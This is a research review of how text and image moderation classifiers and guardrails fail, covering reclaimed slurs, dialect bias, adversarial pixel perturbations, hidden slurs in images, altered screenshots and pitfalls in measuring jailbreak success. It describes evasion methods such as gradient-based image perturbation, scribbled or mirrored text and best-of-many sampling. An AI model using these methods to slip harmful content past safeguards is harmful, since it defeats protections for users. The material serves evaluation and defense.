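Newer models still struggle with text that only hints at harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a test in 28 languages in which models had trouble with subtle harms such as microaggressions, small slights that often depend on context. In Jian and colleagues' tests, rewriting posts with feedback also got many of them past the leading models of 2026, though those rewrites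 combined several of the modes in the table.

### Quotation, counter-speech and reporting

A classifier that confuses use with mention treats a quoted insult as the writer's own. In 2023, GPT-3.5 correctly passed only 41% of the English objections that quote hate speech and 60% of those that refer to it without quoting it. By 2026 the failure had become less common, though MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 16% of the objections that quote hate speech.

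Most of this evidence comes from HateCheck and its translations, where the writer's objection is short and explicit. News reports and victims' accounts have been tested much less, and they are harder because a reporter may quote an insult without saying that it was wrong. Training the classifier to ignore text in quotation marks would be an easy repair, but it would also let anyone get an insult through by adding quotation marks.

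### Reclaimed slurs

With a reclaimed slur, the right verdict can depend on who wrote the post. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether newer systems could replace Perspective for such posts. It used 300 English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word aimed at gay people. The texts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance and Pattichis, 2026), for which at least five members of the relevant community read each text. By majority vote, they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

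Of the eight systems, four were built for moderation (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat). There was no consistent difference in performance between the two groups. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. A program that labelled every use as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

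WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and had an accuracy of 37%, the lowest of any system. Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence of how it performs on social media posts than of how it performs in its intended use. Results were worst for the n-word, where almost every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance.

The systems' published policies explain only some of these errors.

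| System | Relevant part of its policy | Does the policy explain flags on reclaimed slurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Forbids content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics | No. Affectionate use within a group does neither |
| ShieldGemma | Forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group | Partly. A reclaimed slur can fit both clauses |
| Omni-Moderation | Forbids content that expresses, incites or promotes hate | No, on a plain reading, but the policy doesn't set a score threshold |
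| WildGuard | Lists toxic language and hate speech without defining them | Impossible to tell, because its output names no category |

Llama Guard 3 is the clearest case of a classifier failing to follow its own rules. It flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates and gave them largely the same categories as derogatory uses. ShieldGemma's flags could instead come from a problem in its policy, which its developers could address by rewriting one sentence.

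Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation, and the model's F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They describe the change as a uniform drop in violation scores that didn't help the model tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which widened the gap between them. But the lower scores also made derogatory posts easier to miss.

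With the added text, F1 scores rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four of the systems, including ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the missing context. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of definitions, because the second prompt also told the models to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had been asked to suppose this too, but the first prompt left it out. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have been about who was speaking, and some of the improvement may have come from telling the models.

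Another reason for caution is that almost half of the test isn't ordinary social media. Of the 300 texts, 141 came from the dataset built in *Learning from the Worst*, whose annotators invented entries to fool a classifier. The paper reporting the test also describes Omni-Moderation in one place as returning scores for fixed categories and in another as writing out its reasons, which makes its results hard to interpret. The reference labels are also less certain than a majority vote suggests. Chance and Pattichis found that attitudes varied within each community, and they question whether membership alone makes someone a reliable judge.

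Clearer context seems to help. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of HateCheck's short reclaimed cases, compared with roughly 18% to 40% for the four classifiers of 2020 and 2021. Chance and Chang tested none of the leading models of 2026, so their results don't show whether those models still make these errors. A platform could also give its classifier information that these tests left out, such as the author's profile and the conversation around the post.

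### Dialect

The best-documented dialect bias is against African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. The training labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A classifier trained on labels from annotators who weren't told would learn their mistake.

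*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that dialect can raise a classifier's score even if the text never mentions race. The review also describes a loop that could sustain the problem. Toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from language models' training data, which leaves later models with fewer ordinary examples of the dialect to learn from. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

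In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) measured bias in toxic-bert, an older open classifier. On average, it scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Ratios like these can mislead when the scores are tiny, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.0088 wouldn't change the verdict at any normal threshold. To show harm to users, testers need the share of each group's harmless posts that the classifier would flag at the threshold a site uses.

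Nearly all of this evidence concerns one dialect of English and older classifiers, but the problem may well be wider. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local varieties of language, points out that a guardrail that supports a language may still be unreliable in some of its regional forms, and that earlier tests generally reported one score for the whole language.

### Differences between target groups

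Classifiers can also perform differently depending on whom a text is about. Wang and Song's test is good evidence of this because it changes only the group mentioned in each sentence. Comparisons on natural text are harder to interpret, since one group's examples may be more difficult to classify.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for differences between groups when classifiers are attacked. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two English datasets: Jigsaw, which contains human comments, and ToxiGen. An attack with access to the models' internals then replaced words to try to change their verdicts. It succeeded on 33% to 69% of all texts, depending on model and dataset. The paper also reports that accuracy fell almost to zero, but that figure covers only altered texts that had already fooled the classifier.

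The researchers next switched off two small components of the network, the attention heads that contributed most to the errors. The share of verdicts this corrected varied by group, from 9.8 percentage points for ToxiGen texts about Chinese people to 100 points for Jigsaw texts about intellectual disability.

This range shows how unevenly one repair worked across groups, not how often attacks succeeded against each group. Its results also come from two datasets, and several of the most extreme rest on fewer than 30 texts. With BERT on Jigsaw, the repair corrected 49.7 points for texts about Black people and 57.5 for texts about white people, a much smaller difference than the full range. Developers should still check repairs group by group.

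### Fiction and professional purpose

Framing can cause both false alarms and misses. A classifier may flag a harmless crime story because it contains violence, or pass a harmful request because the writer calls it research for a novel. For false alarms, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial portion of them, and some genres more than others. For misses, a 2025 test of ten guardrail models included harmful requests framed as professional work.

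The right verdict here depends heavily on the policy. A fictional threat harms nobody directly, but working instructions for a weapon are just as useful inside a story. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which kinds of content to allow when the purpose is fictional or professional. The synopses are a single set of machine-written English texts, so they provide only limited evidence of how classifiers treat fiction.

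### Mixed languages and scripts

Guardrail developers now claim to cover many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural* mentions PolyGuard, which covers 17, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. It also tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guardrails, on public test suites in eleven languages. The tests compared how well the systems and individual native speakers could rank hateful texts above harmless ones with similar wording.

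The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, and every system fell short in at least seven languages. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages was therefore wider for the more capable systems.

These results are mainly about languages and scripts. There is less evidence on people who switch language in the middle of a sentence. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a 2024 study in which mixed-language prompts led to unsafe behaviour more often than English ones. *MrGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that performed well on tests that included mixed languages, so the problem can be reduced. But its developers generated training data only for languages with large or moderate amounts of text available, which leaves out many of the languages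 that people mix.

### Meaning spread over several messages

Some harms only become visible over a whole conversation. *Harm Is Behavioural* gives the example of someone telling a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sibling might write this while planning a surprise present, and an adult stranger might write it to isolate the child. A classifier that sees only the message couldn't get both right, because the words are identical. It would also need to know who was writing and what they had said before.

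Many other signs of grooming are harmless on their own. A 2016 analysis of 24 chat logs, also cited there, found that offenders relied on praise, small talk and questions about the child's life, which a keyword list would almost entirely miss.

*Harm Is Behavioural* reports no known public dataset of such matched pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, in any language. The crowdworkers in Dinan and colleagues' project showed that some replies are insulting only in context, but those conversations were short and the classifier is now old. This mode is therefore one of the most plausible in the table and one of the least measured. Giving classifiers longer context would also cause new false alarms, since most people who ask a child about their day mean no harm.

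### Repairs that move errors elsewhere

Lowering a classifier's sensitivity to a dialect reduces false alarms for people who speak it, but can also leave them less protected from abuse in that dialect. Raising sensitivity in a language the classifier handles poorly can protect speakers better, but increases false alarms. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found a similar trade-off across commercial services, small classifiers and prompted language models. Some of the systems that filtered harmful content best also blocked too much.

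How much accuracy the repair by Furniturewala and Zubiaga sacrifices depends heavily on the test set. Over 90% of the Jigsaw texts in their main attack were harmless, so most of the errors they corrected there were probably false alarms. Switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered texts by only 1.7 percentage points when 10% of them were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. The repair had apparently made the classifier worse at recognising toxicity, which hardly affected accuracy when few texts were toxic.

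Reporting only one kind of error can also hide a serious failure. In the tests for *Harm Is Behavioural*, the language a system handled worst could appear to be the most fairly treated when languages were compared on false alarms alone. A classifier that can detect almost nothing in a language will flag very little of it, so speakers of that language get few false alarms and almost no protection.

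## How failures on images differ

Platforms also run classifiers on photographs, drawings, memes and screenshots, and companies with image generators run them on the generated pictures. Several failure modes reported for text also occur with images. Other image failures have no real counterpart in text, mainly because an image can change in ways that nobody can see.

### Changes too small to see

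A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually has three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. If every pixel in a beach photo changes by a small amount, such as from (200, 120, 40) to (203, 118, 43), nobody will notice. But a picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 of these numbers, and a classifier combines them all, so thousands of tiny shifts that push the score in the same direction can change the classification.

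Researchers limit these shifts with a single number. For an image x with correct label y, the search looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and ε is the most that any colour value may change. If ε is 8/255, each value may change by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 200 must stay between 192 and 208.

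If the limit on pixel changes is so small that people can't tell the altered photo from the original, both should generally have the same label. Limiting the number of changes doesn't preserve labels as reliably in text. Changing one letter turns "You are now welcome here" into "You are not welcome here", while someone can replace every word of an insult and leave it just as insulting. A text search therefore has to limit the change in meaning, which software measures poorly. Look-alike characters are the closest thing in text to an invisible change, but each letter has only a few of them.

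Gradient-based search also works better on images, because a small step along the gradient produces another valid image. In text, the same step might land between "muppet" and "marvel", where there is no word, so the search has to switch to a real word and check whether that helped.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared random noise with gradient search, testing each classifier on images it had judged correctly. Each colour value could move by about 2.5 steps out of 255. Random noise of that size almost never changed the verdicts of five conventional classifiers, which are small models trained to separate safe images from unsafe ones. After the most effective gradient search, the same classifiers were right on at most 0.3% of the images.

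After that search, two vision-language models, which take an image with a written instruction and answer in words, still classified 47% to 71% of images correctly. The paper concludes that such models are more robust. That may be true, but every search stopped after 100 steps, and steering a written answer may take more steps than steering a single score. Under a different search method, one of the two models classified only 16% of photos from the web correctly.

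The paper's averages also make the conventional classifiers look better than they are, because the averages include the test on random noise. One classifier averaged 30% across four tests, mostly because of its perfect score on noise.

### False alarms on ordinary photos

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to cause false alarms in four guardrail models that judge an image together with a user's request. Most searches of this kind are meant to cause misses. The researchers imagine someone posting altered photos of pets and landscapes online. When other people download the photos and upload them to a chatbot or an editing tool, the guardrail blocks the request.

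The researchers sampled 100 everyday photos from each of two public collections. Their search altered each photo so that the guardrail's internal representation of it resembled those of unsafe images. They then paired the photos with realistic requests that the search hadn't used.

| Limit on each colour value | False alarms across the four guardrails |
|---|---|
| No change | 0–0.4% |
| 8/255 | 70–81% |
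| 16/255 | 76–86% |

The researchers removed photos that one of the guardrails flagged and replaced any request that caused a flag with an unaltered photo, so the top row isn't evidence that these guardrails rarely raise false alarms.

Using new requests made the test much more realistic. An older method that searches against a fixed list of requests caused false alarms 96.5% of the time with those requests but 68.7% of the time with new ones.

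This attack, which alters photos to fool a guardrail, requires access to the guardrail's internals. Photos altered to fool one guardrail fooled the others less than 4% of the time, probably because each model converts images into numbers differently. Operators of a guardrail with published weights therefore have more reason to worry than those with private weights. In one test, compressing or blurring the photos reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%, which is too small a drop to rely on as a defense.

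Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, based on example pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference. People should also check, because a shift of 16 steps can show up as grain in a clear sky. Even if they can see the grain, the photo should still pass, so the guardrail is wrong to flag it. But a moderator would have trouble working out why it was flagged. When a classifier flags a remark about black cats, someone can at least guess which word caused it, but a photo of a beach has no words to suspect.

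### Style, layout and subject

People who post violating images seldom have access to a classifier's internals, and many failures don't require it. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images by searching a large web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for unsafe subjects. Three of the researchers labelled the images under an OpenAI policy with 11 categories. They dropped unclear images, which left about 10,000, 40% of them unsafe.

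They tested the five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V. All eight are now old. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each classifier, and each average includes only the classifiers meant to cover that category.

| Category | Classifiers covering it | Average F1 | GPT-4V's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Sexual | 7 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
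| Violence | 5 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Harassment | 5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Hate | 5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The paper reports averages for hate, harassment and self-harm as below 0.6 in one place and below 0.5 in another, and both are correct. Nudity and gore are mostly visible in the image itself, while recognizing a hateful image often requires knowing what a symbol means. The classifiers also had less training on hate, since several were built mainly to detect nudity.

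F1 doesn't show how differently two classifiers can fail. In the hate category, the conventional classifier Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi symbols as tattoos. GPT-4V's overall F1 also depended on the prompt. It was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the image was safe, 0.68 when the prompt defined the category, and 0.71 when the prompt also told the model to forget its own definition.

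The classifiers that did worse on AI-generated images were mainly those trained on photographs. The filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion had an F1 of 0.83 for sexual images from the web and 0.73 for AI-generated ones. A classifier trained only on AI-generated images scored 0.69 on web images and 0.82 on AI-generated ones. Four of the eight classifiers did worse on AI-generated images and three did better, so the paper's claim that such images degrade performance is too broad. The two collections also contained different scenes and different shares of unsafe images, which affects F1 even if a classifier is equally good at both.

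The researchers clustered the misclassified images by content and looked at the most typical image in each cluster. Among the AI-generated images, classifiers often missed unsafe scenes in the style of a painting and images made up of several smaller pictures in a grid. The researchers used only four clusters per group, to keep the display readable, so they may well have overlooked rarer patterns.

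They then tested both explanations, which many studies of text don't do. They took 40 unsafe photos that the classifiers had judged correctly and made nine versions of each, six in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three with increasingly fine grids. After discarding edits that had changed the content, they had 17 photos and 153 variations left. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer, which supports both explanations, though 17 photos is a small sample. The classifiers were right about every original, so any edit could only lower their accuracy. A harmless edit, such as a slight change in brightness, would have been a useful comparison.

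Domino, a 2022 method, automated the discovery of failures in image classifiers in general. It looks for groups of images that have similar content and on which the classifier makes similar errors, then proposes a description of each group in words. It can describe images this way because some models place pictures and phrases in the same numerical space, so software can look for the phrase closest to a group.

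Whether a classifier has failed on a painting also depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, but they acknowledge that whether unsafe content remains unsafe as art is an open question. If a policy permits artistic nudity, a classifier that allows an oil painting of a nude is correct. The same difficulty arises with fiction in text.

### What surrounds the violating part

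An image classifier can also miss a violation because of what else is in the picture. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, call this a context shift. In their example, most classifiers detect a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one in a group of dressed people. Both images violate a policy against nudity, so the classifier should flag both.

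The researchers used AI tools to generate 36,000 violating images with varied surroundings. This is in effect a large-scale invariance test, since the harmless parts of the scene change while the violation stays. Classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images.

Those percentages describe a collection that the researchers designed to be varied, so they don't show how often classifiers miss such images on a real platform. But generating images makes it easier to identify what caused a miss, because testers can hold the violation roughly constant while they change the setting, the number of people or the objects nearby. Existing photos usually differ in many ways at once. Insults in long, harmless passages cause a similar problem in text, but a tester can copy an insult exactly from one passage to another, while an image generator may draw the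 central figure differently each time.

### Writing inside images and text that has to be seen

To catch an insult in a screenshot, a classifier has to read the words and then classify them, and it can fail at either step. When it misses one, testers can find out which step failed by typing out the words and submitting them as plain text. If the classifier flags the typed version, it probably failed to read the words in the image. If it misses the typed version too, the problem is more likely in how it classifies the language.

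*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied metamorphic testing to this problem, using much the same procedure as MTTM. Annotators looked through 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and found 240 toxic images that someone had apparently altered to evade moderation. The researchers sorted the alterations into 21 kinds and turned each into a relation requiring a picture of a toxic sentence to get the same verdict as the sentence itself.

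Five kinds of alteration change the characters, for example their font or colour. Seven change the layout, for example by setting the words in a circle or reversing their order. Nine change the whole picture, for example by blurring it or drawing lines across it. Scribbled lines accounted for 46% of the altered images, while seven of the other kinds each appeared in only one image.

The team tested five commercial services in early 2023, and for each service at least one kind of change got every test image through. These maximum rates are a poor guide to real evasion. For abusive sentences, scribbling, by far the most common change in practice, got only 6% to 34% of images through. Mirror writing got 86% to 100% through, but the team acknowledges that people also struggle to read it and may have to flip the picture first. Every published rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 images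 per test.

Twenty crowd workers rated 210 of the pictures, ten for each kind of change, and gave them an average toxicity score of 4.46 out of 5. As with MTTM, the average could be this high even if one kind of change made the message unreadable.

The researchers retrained both parts of a research system that reads the characters in an image and then classifies the text. After retraining on 1,000 failed cases, its miss rates fell from 44–100% to 4–36%. As with MTTM's retrained model, the test included only kinds of change that were in the retraining data.

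Writing can also be hidden in the scene itself. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of harmless scenes, such as forests, in which light and shade form a slur or a hate symbol. Annotators found a complete message in 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures. In about a third of these, they could see it only after blurring or shrinking the picture.

Q16, the best of six classifiers, caught 70% of the slurs and 85% of the symbols when they were shown plainly, but only 21% and 25% when they were hidden. Nine vision-language models caught at most 10% of the hidden ones. Q16 did almost as badly on hidden messages that annotators had spotted immediately, so faintness doesn't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to image encoders that respond to fine detail and miss the larger pattern.

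However, three of the six classifiers caught at most 15% of even the plainly visible messages, so hiding the message can't explain all of the misses. Two of those three, Google's SafeSearch and a Microsoft service, have no category for hate, according to the descriptions in *UnsafeBench*. Their misses are better described as gaps in what the services cover.

Newer work suggests that specialised detectors can solve much of this problem. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) describes one that caught 99% of hidden slurs and 96% of hidden symbols in new pictures. Its balanced accuracy was 93% on a mixed test that included harmless hidden digits, so it wasn't flagging every picture with a hidden pattern. *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-free detector for covert offensive writing. Both detectors were built for a known trick, and neither result shows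 that general moderation systems can do the same.

When a text's layout carries its meaning, a classifier that receives only the characters can miss it. Yang and colleagues tested moderation systems that received the characters but not the shape readers saw on the page. Converting each post into a picture for a model that reads images could fix this. However, that model might miss writing that is blurred, crossed out or oddly arranged, and processing every post as a picture would cost more.

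A meme can violate a policy through the combination of its words and picture, even when each is harmless alone. The caption "Here comes our new manager" is harmless above a photo of an office door and insulting above a photo of a clown. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates memes with hateful words, a hateful picture or both from those where only the combination is hateful. This distinction helps testers choose contrast cases. For the manager meme, they should keep the caption and swap the photo, then keep the photo and swap the caption. A classifier that handles the words and picture separately can't get all of these cases right.

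### Text and images side by side

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | One character, which readers can usually see | One colour value, which they usually can't |
| Usual limit on a search | Similar meaning and correct grammar | A maximum shift per colour value, or the same subject in a new style or setting |
| Typical causes of failure | Alarming words in harmless uses, odd spellings, unstated meanings | Unfamiliar styles and layouts, busy scenes, symbols, fine pixel patterns |
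| Role of context | Who is speaking, to whom, and what they said before | The rest of the scene, the caption, and whether the image is art |
| Label checks | People read the altered text | Tiny changes need little checking, but people must look at generated or heavily edited images |
| Search tools | Templates, word substitution, rewriting by language models | Gradients, editing software, image generators |
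| Modes found in both | An insult in a long harmless passage, coded words, fiction, meaning spread over messages | A violation in a busy scene, coded symbols, art, meaning split between picture and caption |

The search tools for text and image classifiers overlap more than they used to, because image testers now often write or generate a prompt and use an image generator to turn it into a test case. This makes it easy to produce thousands of images but makes their labels less reliable. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out that existing datasets typically take an image's label from its prompt, although the same prompt can produce a safe or an unsafe image depending on the generator and the random starting point.

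Automatic judges have the same weakness with images as with text. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to make image generators produce policy-violating pictures, and found that the usual judges either missed real violations or counted harmless borderline pictures as successes. The success rates reported for earlier methods, as high as about 30%, fell to nearly zero when the researchers set strict criteria and calibrated the judges against human labels. Specialised detectors are also unreliable judges. A nudity detector examined in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) was only 68% to 73% accurate on images that people had picked for being easy to recognise.

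Human labels can also be wrong. *VModA* (2025) reports inconsistent labels in several image datasets, including collections of hateful memes, and the publishers have confirmed some of the errors.

### Why error rates for text and images can't be compared

The F1 of 0.35 for hateful images can't be compared directly with the scores above 95% that recent language models get on HateCheck, so the gap is not good evidence that images are much harder. The models are years apart and the measures differ, but the test cases are an even bigger problem for the comparison.

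HateCheck contains short sentences written to have clear labels, and annotators almost always agreed with those labels. The images in *UnsafeBench* came from searches of existing collections, and annotators often disagreed about how to label them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.47. This disagreement limits how well a classifier can score on the test.

That low agreement comes at least partly from how the researchers chose the images. Annotators who checked the hidden slurs and symbols in *Hate in Plain Sight* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 because they were looking for a known message in pictures made to contain it. The same pattern appears in text, as in the later rounds of *Learning from the Worst*.

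The images researchers exclude also affect the rates. Annotators for *UnsafeBench* marked 22% of the images as neither safe nor unsafe, mainly because they were blurred or contained unreadable writing, and the researchers excluded them. People in the metamorphic study had used pictures like these to evade moderation, so the remaining images probably under-represent that failure mode.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair comparison in *Adversarial Nibbler*. They ran a competition to write harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures, for instance by using ketchup to suggest blood. Five trained raters judged both the prompt and the picture in each of about 1,500 submissions, and the researchers compared the raters' judgements with those of automatic classifiers.

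| | Prompts | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items that the classifiers missed | 69% | 14% |
| Safe items that they flagged | 16% | 13% |
| Raters' accuracy on check items with known answers | 82% | 92% |

The paper gives misses as shares of all submissions, 32.8% for prompts and 9.9% for pictures. Even the corrected figures don't show that text is harder to classify, because competitors were trying to disguise only the prompt. They earned points when raters called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The raters may also have judged some prompts by the pictures beside them. Of the unsafe prompts that the text classifiers missed, 87% had produced a picture that raters also called unsafe.

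*Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) also presents the same subjects in text and images. It compiles 75 unsafe concepts, such as assault, with about 1,500 images, and tests whether eight vision-language models can recognise the concepts and judge them to be unsafe. This is a good way to find out whether a model recognises a harm in words but not in a picture. The study does not address how classifiers fail in each medium when someone is trying to evade them.

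Nobody seems to have published an adversarial search of both text and images that uses the same policy, annotators and classifiers for both. Researchers running one would still have to decide how much change to allow in each medium, and there is no obvious way to equate a shift of 8 colour levels with two altered words. They could instead ask people how easily they recognise the violation in each altered text or image, and compare the classifiers' miss rates on cases that people find equally easy.

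## Measuring failures and reporting them

### What a failure rate counts

Suppose testers take 100 insults that a classifier catches, try up to 20 odd spellings of each, and get 40 of the insults past it in a form that readers still recognise. The valid attack success rate is 40%, but this doesn't mean the site misses 40% of insults, because few people try 20 spellings. To measure ordinary misses, testers need a random sample of the site's comments, labelled by people who haven't seen the classifier's decisions. EvoHarmBench's 80% isn't a rate of ordinary misses either, because it covers posts that had already escaped moderation and were then rewritten by software using feedback.

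A site's operators need to know both rates and how often the classifier flags harmless text. The invented results below give all three for each failure mode.

| Failure mode | Violations missed without a search | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Valid attack success, up to 20 tries per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spelling | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Irony | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
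| Quotation | 3 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

This classifier handles odd spellings unless someone deliberately searches for ones that fool it. It misses ironic insults almost as often without such a search as with one, so the developers would learn little from better search methods. Quotation causes by far the most false alarms, though it would seem the least serious problem if the developers considered only attack success.

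None of these rates measures how often a failure mode occurs in real traffic. If one comment in a thousand quotes an insult to object to it, a site with a million comments a day would get 1,000 such comments and wrongly flag about 450. The one-in-a-thousand figure has to come from counting real comments, because a search can't supply it.

### Tries, seeds and thresholds

The number of tries can change a success rate more than the method does. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

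1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 2%, the chance is 2% for one try, 18% for ten, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published research on jailbreaks. One paper had reported that its method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival on 31%, both against a version of the chatbot Llama 2. But it had picked the most promising of 392 answers per request for its own method and used a single answer for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model.

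Those experiments used old chatbots. A content classifier usually gives the same text the same verdict every time, so resubmitting a comment doesn't help unless the classifier samples new reasoning each time. A search that submits 50 different rewrites still benefits from the extra tries, so a fair comparison would give a simple method, such as random misspelling, the same number of tries.

The average success rate per try isn't enough to convert results from one budget to another. If every seed has a 20% chance of success on each try, ten tries succeed on 89% of seeds. If a fifth of the seeds always succeed and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, but ten tries succeed on only 20% of seeds. Testers therefore need to publish results at several budgets, or the result of every try.

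The choice of seed requests matters too. The study of 17 jailbreak methods reported high success on requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. A high success rate on such seeds is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

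An automatic judge can also make two equally weak systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts. In one example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens because the judge leans towards "failed" on one system's answers and towards "succeeded" on the other's. The remedy is to check the judge against human labels separately for each system and each attack method.

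The threshold is easier to report but often missing. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems, including Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard, which can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't. Quoting either figure without saying how "controversial" was counted could make the same model look excellent or mediocre.

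### When a test finds no failures

Imagine that a classifier catches all 300 violating comments in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is m and the comments are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − m)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true miss rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty.

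Medical researchers use the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on an event's rate at 3/n when the event never occurs in n trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. The guide also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a classifier, the equivalent question is whether people read the texts it passed. A tester who relies on an automatic judge might record zero misses only because the judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

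Other formulas give slightly different bounds. Waibl and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which gave a bound of 1.3% for systems that flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. The difference rarely matters, but a report should name the method.

A much larger mistake is to count the wrong trials. A random sample of 300 Bluesky posts, of which about 2.7% break the rules, would contain roughly eight violations. Catching all eight gives an upper bound of 31% on the miss rate. The bound also rises when testers divide a sample among failure modes. Three hundred violating comments spread evenly over 15 modes leave 20 for each, and a clean result on 20 gives a bound of 14%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients in this way. It also warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen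 look more common than it is, because the true rate may be far below the bound.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. One of the collections in *BELLS-O* has 8,233 harmful prompts, but software made all of them by disguising the same ten requests in hundreds of ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 91.8% of them. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. Waibl and colleagues accounted for the shared requests and got a margin of about 8 points. HateCheck's templates raise the same problem, as does any search that produces many variants of one seed.

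Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much evidence a clean result provides. In a test of 520 independent prompts, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for very rare ones.

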